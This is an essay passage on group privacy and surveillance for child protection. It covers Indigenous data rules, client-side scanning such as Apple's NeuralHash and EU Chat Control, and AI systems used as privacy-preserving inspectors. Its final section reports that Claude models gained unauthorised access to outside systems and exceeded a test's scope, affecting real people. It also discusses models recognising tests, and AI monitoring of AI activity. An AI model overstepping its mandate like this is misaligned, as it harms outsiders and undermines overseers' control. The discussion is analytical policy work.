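The American legal scholar Edward Bloustein gave an early account of a group's claim not to be watched in *Individual and Group Privacy* (1978). People need to confide in one another, make plans and act together, and they can't do so freely if outsiders are listening. He called their claim to privacy the "right to huddle". In 1958, for example, the US Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership lists of the civil rights organisation NAACP, because exposed members would have faced reprisals and others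 would have been afraid to join.

Bloustein derives the group's right from the freedom of individuals to associate. A member who wants to talk to a doctor about her injuries is using her own freedom, so the group cannot invoke that freedom to silence her. But the account fits a club better than a community into which people are born, because a four-year-old has not chosen to belong to it.

*Group Privacy* (2017), a collection edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, asks whether a group can hold a right to privacy. Floridi argues that it sometimes can, because data analysts now often care about types of people and hardly at all about particular individuals. He compares individuals to sardines: fishermen try to catch the shoal, so protecting the shoal may be the only way to save the sardine. Taylor looks at phone records from Ivory Coast that, even with the names removed,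 could reveal where groups of people were moving during a conflict. Van der Sloot examines how a group right would fit into European human rights law, which was built mainly around individual complaints.

A right held by a group needs someone to exercise it. An Aboriginal community has elders and a council who could do this, though they may disagree. When a computer groups people because they share a postcode and a shopping habit, they have no spokesman and may not know that they are a group.

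In *Two Concepts of Group Privacy* (2020), Michele Loi and Markus Christen distinguish two things that such a right might protect. One is information that members share only among themselves, such as the details of a ceremony. The other is what outsiders can infer about people because they belong to the group. The two need different safeguards, because controlling who hears a secret doesn't prevent outsiders from drawing inferences from data that no member thought of as secret.

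Suppose a health survey covers 1,000 people in a community and finds that 300 drink heavily. Differential privacy can stop anyone from working out whether a particular woman is among the 300, but an official could still conclude that people like her have a 30 per cent chance of drinking heavily and restrict her benefits on that basis. Income management harmed people in this way. Hiding individual answers would not protect the 700 who don't drink heavily from a rule based on the survey.

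A general right against inference would go too far, however, because it would let a group suppress findings that doctors need, such as an unusually high rate of ear disease among its children. A better rule would let officials use group statistics to decide where to offer a service, but require evidence about an individual before restricting that person.

### Opacity and control of data

The Martinican writer Édouard Glissant defended a broader claim in *Poetics of Relation* (1990). He distrusted the demand that people make themselves understandable before others will accept them, because the outsider usually sets the standard by which they are judged. He argued that everyone has a "right to opacity", meaning a right not to be reduced to someone else's categories. He thought people could still live and work together without fully understanding one another.

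This explains part of what was humiliating about the signs and the special bank card, which showed every shopkeeper what kind of person was paying. But opacity is a poor guide to what an inspector may ask. An enforcer can see that a child has a broken arm without understanding her community's idea of kinship, but it can easily misunderstand that idea when it tries to find out who is responsible for her.

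People in these communities don't always want to be left unseen, either. Robin Granites, a Warlpiri elder whose granddaughter died in 2026, said that "we are not hiding anything", but that people don't listen. Stanley and Langton quote him on the shortage of interpreters and on officials who simplify or misread what families tell them. More observation would not correct these problems and could produce more misunderstandings.

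Indigenous organisations have developed practical rules to address the same concerns. First Nations in Canada drew up the OCAP principles in 1998. OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. Under these principles, a First Nation should collectively own the information about its people, decide how others may use it, be able to see it and physically hold it. The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, stand for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They focus more than OCAP on what happens after data has been shared.

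A dispute between the Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, and Arizona State University shows why possession matters. In the 1990s many Havasupai gave blood to the university's researchers, believing it would help explain the tribe's high rate of diabetes. Researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the migration work contradicted the tribe's account of its own origins. The consent form was broadly worded, but members said they had never agreed to these other studies. In 2010 the university returned the remaining samples and paid $700,000 to 41 people. Removing the donors' names would not have met the objection, because the findings were about the Havasupai as a people.

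### When leaders hide harm

Whoever controls a community's data can suppress it. A council with the power to refuse a survey of family violence might do so to protect a chairman who beats his wife. In 2015 *The Guardian* reported on a redacted version of the task force's findings, which the TJ Ryan Foundation summarises. According to the findings, child abuse and domestic violence would remain "chronically undisclosed", and some communities were vulnerable to exploitation by their own leaders. This is the most serious objection to group privacy, because the people it endangers have the least say over when the group invokes it.

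Some officials told the Special Rapporteur that Aboriginal leadership structures were partly dysfunctional and shut out women, children and the elderly. He urged caution about this view, noting that women had taken prominent and often leading roles in all his community meetings. Bess Price, a Warlpiri activist who supported the intervention, complained that its opponents had guided his visit. Both may have been right about the women they had met, since a woman who speaks confidently at a public meeting may still be unable to say there what her brother has done.

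The objection rules out giving leaders the final say on harm to members, but it does not justify giving the state access to everything, because much of what a community wants to keep private does not affect anyone's safety. A community could keep outsiders away from its ceremonies and genealogies but have no power to stop a member from seeing a doctor, making a complaint or speaking privately with an outsider. If the suspected harm took place during a ceremony, the community would have to address the suspicion in another way, as a state must under managed access.

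Another reply concerns the state itself. The legal scholar Miriam Zucker argues in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability* that the state has often helped to create the danger, yet political theorists treat it as a bystander that must choose between intervening and staying out. In Canada, an 1869 law, not an ancient custom, took Indian status away from Indigenous women who married men without it, and many lost the right to live on reserve land. The same law introduced band councils that only men could elect, and some of these councils later resisted taking the women back. In South Africa, colonial courts and officials wrote down a version of customary law that made women legal minors for life, probably exaggerating how subordinate they had been.

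Something similar may be keeping Aboriginal women from reporting violence. Australian authorities took many Aboriginal children from their families until about 1970, and removals are still common. Some women who suffer violence fear they will lose their children if they report it, according to a Crikey article on research by the Australian Institute of Criminology. If this fear keeps them silent, an enforcer that readily removes children will hear of fewer cases, and may take the silence as a reason for closer surveillance.

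Zucker would start by fixing what the state can repair, such as poor access to welfare and legal aid. She also wants help for "gradational exit", in which a woman withdraws from a particular practice or an unwanted marriage without leaving her community. This suits people who would lose everything by leaving, and it requires little monitoring, because a woman can ask a lawyer for help without the state first investigating her family. But it works slowly, and a young child can't use it. The state has the same duty to protect a child at immediate risk even when it is partly to blame for the danger.

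### Sharing the power to look

Communities and outside authorities could share control of the data. A joint board might approve each new use of a community's statistics, with both sides having to agree. The figures would have to cover enough people to avoid identifying anyone, since in a settlement of 300, publishing that one child had been abused could identify her. The board should never receive individual complaints, because if OCAP's principles of access and possession extended to case files, a leader could look up who had accused him.

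The two sides could also choose inspectors together. Each side might strike three names from a list of ten, and inspectors could be drawn by lot from the rest, so that neither side could appoint a friend. Women chosen independently of the council should make some of the community's strikes. The Special Rapporteur recommended negotiated agreements that could vary between communities, which would allow such arrangements.

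The third possibility is for communities to run child protection themselves under outside review. SBS News' *'White NGOs' told to let Indigenous groups run NT's child protection system* reports that a royal commission favoured community-led services in 2017. Stanley and Langton now want the law to transfer authority, money and information to organisations that Aboriginal communities control. Langton's support is somewhat more persuasive because she had also wanted the Crime Commission to keep investigating.

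They point to Aboriginal maternity programmes, which have raised attendance at antenatal care and reduced the number of children taken from their families. These results are good evidence that people use services they trust, but weaker evidence that a local agency would investigate a powerful family, particularly when the investigator is related to the suspect.

Outside reviewers could test for that by reopening closed cases. Suppose a community agency handles 200 reports a year and reviewers re-examine 40 at random. If the agency has wrongly closed 20 to protect relatives, the sample has about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it has wrongly closed only two, the chance falls to about 36 per cent. Reviewing every file would be better where the numbers are small, and it has been shown to be feasible. In New South Wales, an Aboriginal-led review under the law professor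 Megan Davis read the files of all 1,144 Aboriginal children who had entered care in one year. Files contain only what someone has reported, so children and adults would also need a way to complain directly to an outsider.

The Territory has not yet properly tried such a system. In 2023–24 its government spent A$34.9 million on home-based care from outside providers and A$4.1 million on services for relatives who take children in. In April 2026 Granites's five-year-old granddaughter was abducted from a camp in Alice Springs and died. The government set up an inquiry, initially led by a former police commissioner and with no Aboriginal leader on the panel. By Granites's account, the alleged perpetrator had recently left prison, and nobody had arranged for him to return to his home community. The authorities already knew about his release and could have planned for it without access to anyone's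 home.

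## Scanning private messages for child abuse material

Some child abusers photograph the abuse and send the pictures to other people, which leaves evidence outside the home. Software can search millions of accounts for such pictures without anyone entering a house. An autonomous community could find this attractive if the enforcer could identify the abusers and learn nothing about anyone else. Whether that is possible depends largely on what the software has to determine.

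### Copies and judgements

The narrower technique, fingerprint matching, uses software to reduce each picture to a short code, or hash, and compare it with the hashes of pictures that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. Some hashes change completely if a single pixel changes, so they find only exact copies. A perceptual hash changes little, if at all, after small edits. A simple version shrinks the picture to a grid of grey squares and records whether each square is lighter or darker than its neighbour. Resizing the picture alters few of these comparisons, so the software can still recognise it.

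The most widely used tool, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, is more than 15 years old. Tests suggest that it wrongly matches no more than one picture in 50 billion, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), a review of scanning under a temporary EU law. Matching can be this accurate because people judge whether a picture shows abuse before they add it to the list, so the computer only has to recognise copies, much as SecureDNA recognises listed DNA fragments.

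But a list contains only pictures that somebody has already found, so it misses new photographs and new AI-generated images. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for reports of abuse material, received 4,700 reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024.

To find new material, companies use classifiers, programs trained on labelled examples to estimate how likely an image is to show abuse. Other classifiers score conversations for signs of grooming, in which an adult approaches a child for sexual purposes. A classifier has to assess how old someone looks, whether nudity is sexual, or whether two people flirting are both teenagers. Sometimes the picture alone isn't enough to determine whether it shows abuse. *The New York Times* reported in 2022 that a father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's swollen genitals for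 a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company closed his account and kept it closed even after the police cleared him.

Matching mainly stops the circulation of pictures of past abuse, which benefits the people in them. A classifier is more likely to lead to a child who is in danger now, so it is more useful for enforcing a harm floor, but it is also more intrusive.

### One year of Microsoft's traffic

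Microsoft told the European Commission that it processed 9.6 billion items worldwide in 2024 and identified just over 26,000 as abuse material, or 0.00027 per cent. At PhotoDNA's estimated error rate, that volume would produce about 0.2 false matches a year, so most years would have none.

Suppose Microsoft instead ran a classifier with a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the figure the Commission gives for one made by Thorn, a child protection organisation. It would flag about 9.6 million innocent items. Even if it found all 26,000 abusive ones, only about 0.27 per cent of its flags would be correct. The true number of abusive items is probably higher, since the 26,000 are only those Microsoft identified, but even with ten times as many, the classifier would flag about 37 innocent items for each abusive one. Bostrom's Panopticon has the same problem with false positives.

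The Commission obscures this problem by equating Thorn's 0.1 per cent with 99 per cent precision. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, and it depends on how rare the material is. To reach 99 per cent precision on Microsoft's traffic, a classifier that found all 26,000 items could wrongly flag only about 260 others, or one in 37 million.

Human reviewers could correct most of these errors. At ten seconds per picture, about 16 full-time staff could check 9.6 million pictures in a year. The greater harm is to privacy, because the reviewers would see millions of lawful pictures, probably including many of people's own children in the bath.

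In practice, software that detects grooming does better than this example might suggest, though still far worse than matching. Moderators at Yubo, a social app, took no action on 20 per cent of the cases its software flagged in 2023 and 13 per cent in 2024. Yubo's figures don't show how much grooming the software missed.

### Apple's design

Microsoft can scan these items because its servers can read them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message, so any check has to take place on a device, before encryption or after decryption. Engineers call this client-side scanning. Apple announced the best-known design in August 2021, for photos on their way to its iCloud storage service. It was meant to work as follows:

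1. Apple takes fingerprints that appear on the lists of at least two child protection organisations in different jurisdictions. It blinds them with a secret key and stores the result on every phone.
2. Before uploading a photo, the phone computes its fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash.
3. The phone attaches an encrypted voucher containing the fingerprint and a low-resolution copy of the photo. Apple can open the outer layer only if the photo matches the list, and the phone does not learn whether it did.
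4. An inner layer stays locked until the account has about 30 matches.
5. Apple then opens the matching vouchers and checks the copies with a second fingerprint program. If a human reviewer confirms that they show abuse, Apple closes the account and sends a report to NCMEC.

The lock in step 4 uses threshold secret sharing. In a version that needs only two matches, the phone hides the key as the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7 and the line is y = 7 + 3x, the first matching voucher might give Apple the point (1, 10). Infinitely many lines pass through that point, so Apple still knows nothing about the key. A second point, (2, 13), determines the line and reveals the key, 7. Apple's version needed 30 points. Phones would also occasionally send dummy matches so that Apple could not count the real ones below the threshold.

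Apple claimed that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. In its tests, NeuralHash produced three false matches in 100 million pictures, and Apple assumed a worse rate of one in a million to be safe. At that rate, a library of a million photos would contain one false match on average, and the chance of it containing 30 would be far below one in a trillion.

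That calculation assumes errors are independent, but a burst of nearly identical photos could all wrongly match the same entry. People could also cause errors deliberately. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced unrelated pictures with identical fingerprints. Apple replied that this was not the final version and that the second program and the reviewer would catch forgeries. This answers the fear of false accusations well, but it doesn't address abusers who alter a picture so that it no longer matches.

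Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 after protests from customers and researchers, and abandoned it in December 2022. In a 2023 letter to a campaign group that wanted the plan revived, Apple's director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning everyone's stored data would create new weaknesses for thieves to exploit, and that searching for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance. Apple had originally promised to refuse if governments asked it to search for anything else.

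### What else could go on the list

Apple's critics had made the same argument in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), by Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and twelve other computer scientists. Scanning software on a phone works equally well whatever the list contains, so a government could order a company to add a protest leaflet or a banned religious text. Users could not see the change because the list is encrypted. Abelson and his colleagues also point out that people can keep files off a company's servers, whereas a scanner on the phone could in principle search every file on it.

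Ronald Rivest, one of the paper's authors, also helped create SecureDNA, which checks DNA orders against a secret list too. The two positions are compatible because a phone holds much of a person's private life, while someone who misused SecureDNA's list could only interfere with orders for one product.

Companies have already extended fingerprint lists beyond child abuse material. In 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of fingerprints for terrorist material, which is harder to define because a journalist and a recruiter may post the same video. The companies chose to do this on their own platforms, so the example shows that the technique spreads easily, but not that governments would use it against dissidents.

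Defenders of scanning make a serious case that safeguards can protect against secret additions to the list of images. Under Apple's plan, a government would have had to get a picture onto two independent lists in different jurisdictions, find someone with 30 matches, and get past Apple's reviewer. Every phone would have carried the same list, and users could have checked this against a published code. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, senior officials at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, made a similar case in *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022). They suggested that child protection groups around the world could jointly certify the list, and saw no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations.

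These safeguards would make it hard to extend the list in secret, but they would do much less to stop a parliament from openly ordering companies to accept a new category and change the review. An autonomous community with unpopular practices has most to fear from open extension. The community would be safer if a body it helped to choose had to approve each new category, though no single community should be able to block the removal of abuse pictures.

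### The EU's temporary permission

In December 2020, the EU's rules on confidential communications began to cover messaging and webmail services, making it unclear whether their existing scanning was legal. In July 2021 the EU passed a temporary exemption, which it later extended to 3 April 2026. The exemption let companies, not their users, choose whether to scan.

In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would require services to detect, report and remove abuse material and to detect grooming, according to the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The proposal covered encrypted messages, and opponents called it "Chat Control". The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both narrowed it. By June 2026 neither side's negotiating mandate included orders for general scanning,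 according to a Council progress note also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). *No final deal on EU child abuse draft law* (Tar, 2026) reports that negotiators did not agree on detection that month but settled almost everything else.

Meanwhile, talks on renewing the temporary permission failed in March 2026, and it expired on 3 April. The next day Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snapchat announced that they would keep scanning anyway, according to Agence Europe's *Despite expiry of ePrivacy derogation, four internet giants will continue*.

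Parliament approved a new version on 9 July, and the Council adopted it later that month. It runs until 3 April 2028. The European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from the ePrivacy directive* (2026) excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" appear to rule out scanning a message on the phone just before encryption. A person must confirm new material or suspected grooming before the company reports it. Under the law, software that scans text may detect suspicious patterns but must not be able to deduce what a conversation is about. It seems hard for a program to recognise grooming without doing something close to that.

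The permanent law was still unfinished in early December 2026. At least nine governments want companies to be free to search for known pictures, new pictures and grooming, according to a leaked German cable described in the anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Parliament would allow searches only for known material, against specific users and with prior approval. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that negotiators were discussing whether to extend voluntary scanning and also introduce broader detection orders, which would compel a service to scan. According to Reuter, the German bar association warns that a proposal from Ireland, which chairs the Council, would drop the voluntary scheme's explicit protection of encrypted messages and so could permit client-side scanning.

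Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December. O'Keeffe (2026) reports in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, urged Ireland to secure a deal without delay. Breyer (2026) reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*, a campaigner's page, that nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against general scanning.

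Parliament's version would protect most people's privacy, but it depends on someone already suspecting the right person. Like complaint-triggered enforcement, it could miss a man whom nobody suspects, leaving him free to go on sending pictures. Checking everyone's messages against known abuse pictures can find him while revealing very little about anyone else. On unencrypted services, this avoids most of the objections to classifiers, as long as the list of known pictures stays under independent control.

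### Reports, police and children

Companies send most of their reports to NCMEC, which forwards those that concern Europe. The European Commission gives these totals:

| Reports concerning the EU | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All reports | 1,503,000 | 1,344,000 | 951,000 |
| From chat, messaging or email | 1,015,000 | 832,000 | 344,000 |
| About grooming | 7,700 | 32,300 | 106,100 |

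Reports from messaging services fell by 59 per cent in 2024. NCMEC attributes the worldwide drop partly to services that adopted end-to-end encryption and stopped scanning, so the amount of abuse may not have changed.

Many reports are of no use to the police. Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports in 2024 and judged just under half of them irrelevant under German criminal law. Irish police confirmed abuse material in 852 of 4,192 referrals from 2020, about a fifth, and classed 471 as false positives. Denmark opened 2,097 cases in 2024 after receiving 10,918 reports, though one case can cover several reports.

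Companies report far lower error rates. Google's reviewers confirmed all but 10 of the 1,834 items that its matching software flagged in 2024. The difference is partly because a company may correctly report a picture that is legal in the recipient's country, or send too little information to identify anyone. Some company figures also understate errors. Meta's error rate of 0.12 per cent includes only decisions that it reversed, so an innocent user who never appealed would count as correctly flagged.

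Nobody knows how many children scanning has rescued. EU countries told the Commission they identified 22,473 child victims in 2024, but 19,344 of these were in Germany, whose figure includes cases with no connection to the internet. Austria, which counts only children identified through NCMEC's reports, found six from 18,276 reports. A child in a picture sent from Austria may live in another country, so the low figure doesn't show that the reports were nearly useless.

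The Commission acknowledges that nobody can calculate the total, but still infers that the reports helped to identify a significant number of victims, which is plausible. It also says that the data cannot settle whether scanning is proportionate, but that there are "no indications" that it is not, which means little when the data are so poor. In a separate statement, *La Comisión celebra el acuerdo político sobre las normas de Derecho penal*, the Commission says that up to 80 per cent of investigations into child sexual abuse begin with companies' reports. This shows how heavily the police rely on scanning, but not how many of the children they would have found without it.

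The lapse in the spring of 2026 might have allowed a comparison, but four of the largest companies kept scanning throughout. A simpler improvement would be for every police force to record how it first learned of each child it identifies.

### Abuse that nobody records

Even a perfect scanner would examine only what people record and put on a service that scans. The footage of the caning at Klosterzimmern came from a camera that a reporter had hidden there. At the Texas ranch, the evidence of underage marriage was largely in the sect's own records and the girls' statements, which would not match a list of abuse images. An abuser can also keep photographs on a camera that he never connects to the internet.

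Scanning is least useful in communities that avoid modern technology. An Amish settlement without smartphones would produce almost no reports, even if adults there were abusing children. An enforcer that took this as a sign of safety would repeat the mistake of trusting a lack of complaints, when most abuse never reaches officials. Someone would still have to meet the children to check whether they were safe.

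## An AI system as the inspector

A more capable AI system might question a head teacher, compare a colony's accounts with what is in its barns, or find out that a worrying picture was meant for a doctor, none of which the software that scans photographs can do. Unlike a human inspector, it could also delete everything it had learned afterwards. An enforcer could then examine a community much more closely while people outside learned much less about it.

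### Guarding states or guarding people

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes using a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, to keep the peace between states. The name comes from the night-watchman state, an idea Nozick popularised, in which the government only protects people from violence and theft and keeps its monopoly on force.

The system would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, and would block or audit any training run that might create a rival. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the system would warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead, the system would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone.

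The author devotes three sentences to "minimally intrusive surveillance". The system has to observe the world in enough detail to keep the peace, which the author considers easy for invasions and a little trickier for bioterrorism, but probably "not that hard". Much depends on that guess. Satellites can detect tanks gathering at a border, but Bostrom imagined the freedom tag for threats like someone making a pathogen in a spare room.

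States would still handle small crimes, such as one-off murders. This drops most of the harm floor, since the system would ignore the canings at Klosterzimmern and the underage marriages in Texas. It also keeps the mandate narrow, as the Substack essay on UniGov recommends, but the author then widens it by having the night watchman also prevent AI-enforced authoritarianism from becoming permanent and stop countries from extorting concessions in negotiations. To do that, the system would have to judge how governments treat their citizens and know what diplomats say to one another.

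An older proposal, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), would protect each individual. The paper discusses a future from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in communities called polises. Yudkowsky worried that if defence became stronger than attack, a ruling class could shut itself in with countless victims and torture them, and nobody outside could break in. He proposed a "Sysop", an AI that would serve as the operating system beneath every community. Each polis might still have its own system on top, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse another sentient being.

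Yudkowsky hoped that the Sysop's presence on Earth would be "utterly unobtrusive". People could do what they liked with their own property, but the system would refuse if someone tried to turn theirs into a laser aimed at your house. The Sysop would also prevent people from creating an AI on a home computer in order to torment it, so it would have to monitor every home computer constantly, even if people never noticed. Yudkowsky accepted that if no single entity could safely hold such power, several independent civilisations would be better.

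### One finding, then erasure

An AI inspector could have much less power than either of these guardians if it only reported what it found. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, suggest giving a digital mind full access to a private computer. The digital mind would report whether criminal activity was taking place and then discard its memories of the inspection. If its source code were public, anyone could check how it worked.

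*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar arrangement in more detail. In one of its examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores customers' data unsafely, and the company wants to keep its business secrets private.

1. The two sides agree on a model, the exact question, what the model may read and which answers it may give.
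2. The model reads the company's code and database inside a sealed environment, where it cannot change anything.
3. It can answer only "yes" or "no", and a filter blocks any other output.
4. Both sides learn of a "yes", and the system keeps nothing it has read.

The design depends on three assumptions. The model must carry no information from one job to the next. Information must flow only along agreed routes, and both sides must be able to verify that the right model is answering the right question. The model must also be trustworthy and good enough at the task. In January 2025, Shumailov and colleagues considered all three only partly achievable. For example, the secure mode of Nvidia's H100 chips did not ensure that memory stayed confidential or that data from the last job was erased, so operators would have to isolate the machine and switch it off and on again.

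Full verification also requires the model to be public. A dishonest community could then test records on its own copy until it found a set that fooled the model. Keeping the model secret would make this harder, but honest communities would then have to trust the enforcer about what was inspecting them.

Cryptography can already answer some questions without revealing the data, and its guarantees are stronger than an AI model's. But an AI model can deal with questions that nobody can turn into an exact calculation.

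| | Cryptographic methods | A trusted model |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable question | One with an exact definition | One that needs judgement |
| Example | How much of a material do three communities hold in total? | Do these school records describe abuse? |
| Basis for trust | Mathematical assumptions, and sometimes that the parties do not collude | The model's ability and honesty, and the security of its surroundings |
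| Cost | Low for small calculations, but rises with their complexity | The cost of running the model |

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a model on a problem that suits cryptography. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether colourings of 1,000 random networks gave every pair of connected points different colours. It recognised only 14 per cent of the valid colourings, though 83 per cent of those it called valid were valid. The model succeeded more often in writing a correct program to check the colouring than in checking it directly. Leading models have long surpassed Gemini 1.5 Flash, but an AI inspector should still leave exact questions to ordinary software where it can.

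Shumailov and colleagues imagine a model that reviews a rented building's camera recordings each evening and alerts the landlord only if the tenant has caused severe damage. A similar system at Klosterzimmern could have monitored the harm floor in a way that visits could not. It could have reported each day whether an adult had hit a child, and no official would have had to watch the families. However, the families would have had to live with cameras, and a parent could have taken a child into a room without one.

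Erasure also makes mistakes hard to correct. A wrongly accused community could not question an inspector that had given no reasons and kept no evidence. Keeping the records encrypted for a few months, with the community holding one of the keys, would be better because a judge could examine the records on appeal. Running the same model again would be a poor substitute, because it would probably make the same mistake.

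### Whether it matters if no human sees

Surveillance harms people mostly through what others do with the information. A neighbour gossips, an employer dismisses someone, or an official uses a secret for a purpose nobody agreed to. If a machine reads a woman's letters, finds no breach and erases them, none of this can happen, and it is hard to say what she has lost. On this view, she has no more reason to complain than a traveller whose bag Garfinkel's dog has sniffed and ignored.

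A woman who is thinking of leaving her husband may still hide it even from her sister if she knows a machine will read her letters, because she cannot verify that it searches only for weapons. This effect depends on what people believe about the system, so even a perfectly private one could silence them until they came to trust it, which could take a long time in a community that an enforcer had already misled.

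Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility that an AI could violate privacy "merely by thinking", for example by working out someone's inner thoughts from their public behaviour. If doing so is itself a violation, deleting the result would not undo it. It seems doubtful that an unconscious program violates privacy if it reveals nothing, but the idea is more plausible if the inspector is conscious, because then somebody has seen the private information.

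Another objection is about power. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, draws on the political theorist Philip Pettit, who defines people as free only when no one has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, whether or not anyone uses it. By this standard, the subjects of a kind dictator are not free, and neither are people whose private lives are stored on a server that an official could open at will. Dividing the keys among independent parties reduces this power, but people are still subject to it if they cannot contest how the parties use the keys.

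Someone could also change the list of questions, as Apple's critics feared would happen to its list of pictures. A general-purpose model would not need new fingerprints, because changing one sentence in its instructions could make it start looking for people who planned to leave the community. Even if the model answers only yes or no, twenty well-chosen questions are enough to single out one person among a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million.

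Rost describes three ways an AI authority's mandate might grow. Legislatures may give it more tasks because it did the first ones well. In a crisis, it may exceed its powers, and governments may approve this afterwards because it worked. The boundaries of its mandate may also be vague from the start. He suggests a different safeguard for each: constitutional limits that are hard to change, crisis procedures agreed in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about the boundaries. For an AI inspector, that could mean publishing every question, limiting the number of questions, and giving communities a say in adding more.

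Using an AI system as the inspector therefore addresses a community's fear that its private affairs will be exposed, but does much less about its fear that the people who control the system will misuse their power. A community might reasonably prefer an AI inspector to human ones if it trusts the people who decide what the system is asked. Otherwise, it would be safer with a test that physically cannot detect anything except its target, such as wiping surfaces to check for uranium.

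### Rules for an AI guardian

The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who helped devise the zero-knowledge warhead test, opposes any central AI guardian. In his July 2026 essay *All Watched Over*, he argues that nobody, including a well-meaning AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence, because a model's good character cannot replace the democratic process. He notes that there were real Soviet spies in the McCarthy era and that the US National Security Agency was dealing with real terrorists when Edward Snowden worked there, but writes that in hindsight the loss of freedom was not worth it. He expects an attempt at perfect safety to fail and to take away people's liberty.

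This objection is strong against the Sysop and against a night watchman that can disarm armies, but weaker against an inspector that can only answer an agreed question. Barak's decentralised future also has a problem, which the night-watchman author points out. If many people have powerful AI, small groups could use it for bioterrorism. Barak wants safeguards and evidence that they work, but a decentralised world might need such safeguards in many more places.

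Rost asks what it would take to keep a superintelligent authority within bounds. He specifies five conditions:

- The system is far more capable than any human institution and has a defined role.
- A constitution limits it to a particular field, such as checking compliance with treaties.
- Lower levels of government keep every power they have not delegated.
- Human institutions can restrict, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
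- Its authority comes up for renewal at regular intervals.

The night watchman falls short on the last two. Under the proposal, people could amend or retire it only if all the world's major powers agreed, so any one of them could keep it running against the wishes of the others. If it instead needed regular renewal, it would lapse unless enough governments still wanted it.

Rost argues that even an authority that met all five conditions would have serious problems. He applies six tests: legitimacy, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails. He finds structural failures on four. Better design might keep the scope limited and avoid a single point of failure, for example by having several AI systems check one another. But he thinks legitimacy and domination need new political theory, because citizens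 could neither follow the system's reasoning nor effectively contest its decisions.

Rost compares this with a central bank. Even if a bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its governor, judge its results and appoint someone else. Each check can work without the others because the overseers understand enough to use it. If an AI system greatly surpasses its overseers, all of these checks weaken at once.

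These difficulties are smaller for an inspector whose findings people can test. If it reports a hidden laboratory, someone can go and look. A report that a community has no laboratory is harder to check, but the enforcer could secretly plant breaches to see whether the inspector finds them. If it finds all of 100 planted breaches, the enforcer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses no more than about 3 per cent of similar ones. This holds only if the inspector does not recognise planted breaches and treat them differently.

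### Evidence from current systems

AI systems can already inspect far more records than people can. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million records of its models' activity for signs that the models had reached the internet during tests and done harm there. A first scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Anthropic's model Claude then reviewed. A person spending one minute on each of these and working 1,800 hours a year would have needed about 85 years.

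The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and nothing else as serious. Finding known cases is only modest evidence that a system can find unknown ones. An earlier AI search had overlooked a set of relevant records, including those of the fourth incident. Anthropic noticed this while gathering material for METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. Claude was also checking other versions of Claude, which might share its blind spots.

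An AI inspector with broad access must also stay within its instructions. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. This is a good reason to seal an inspector's environment physically instead of relying on the model to stay inside it. The figure does not show how often an AI inspector would exceed its mandate, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and the safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off.

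Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities or severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also acknowledges that the models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes. Either would weaken the evidence from planted breaches.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) broadly accepted that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. These findings offer little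 reassurance about a night watchman, which would have to be more capable than every other system.

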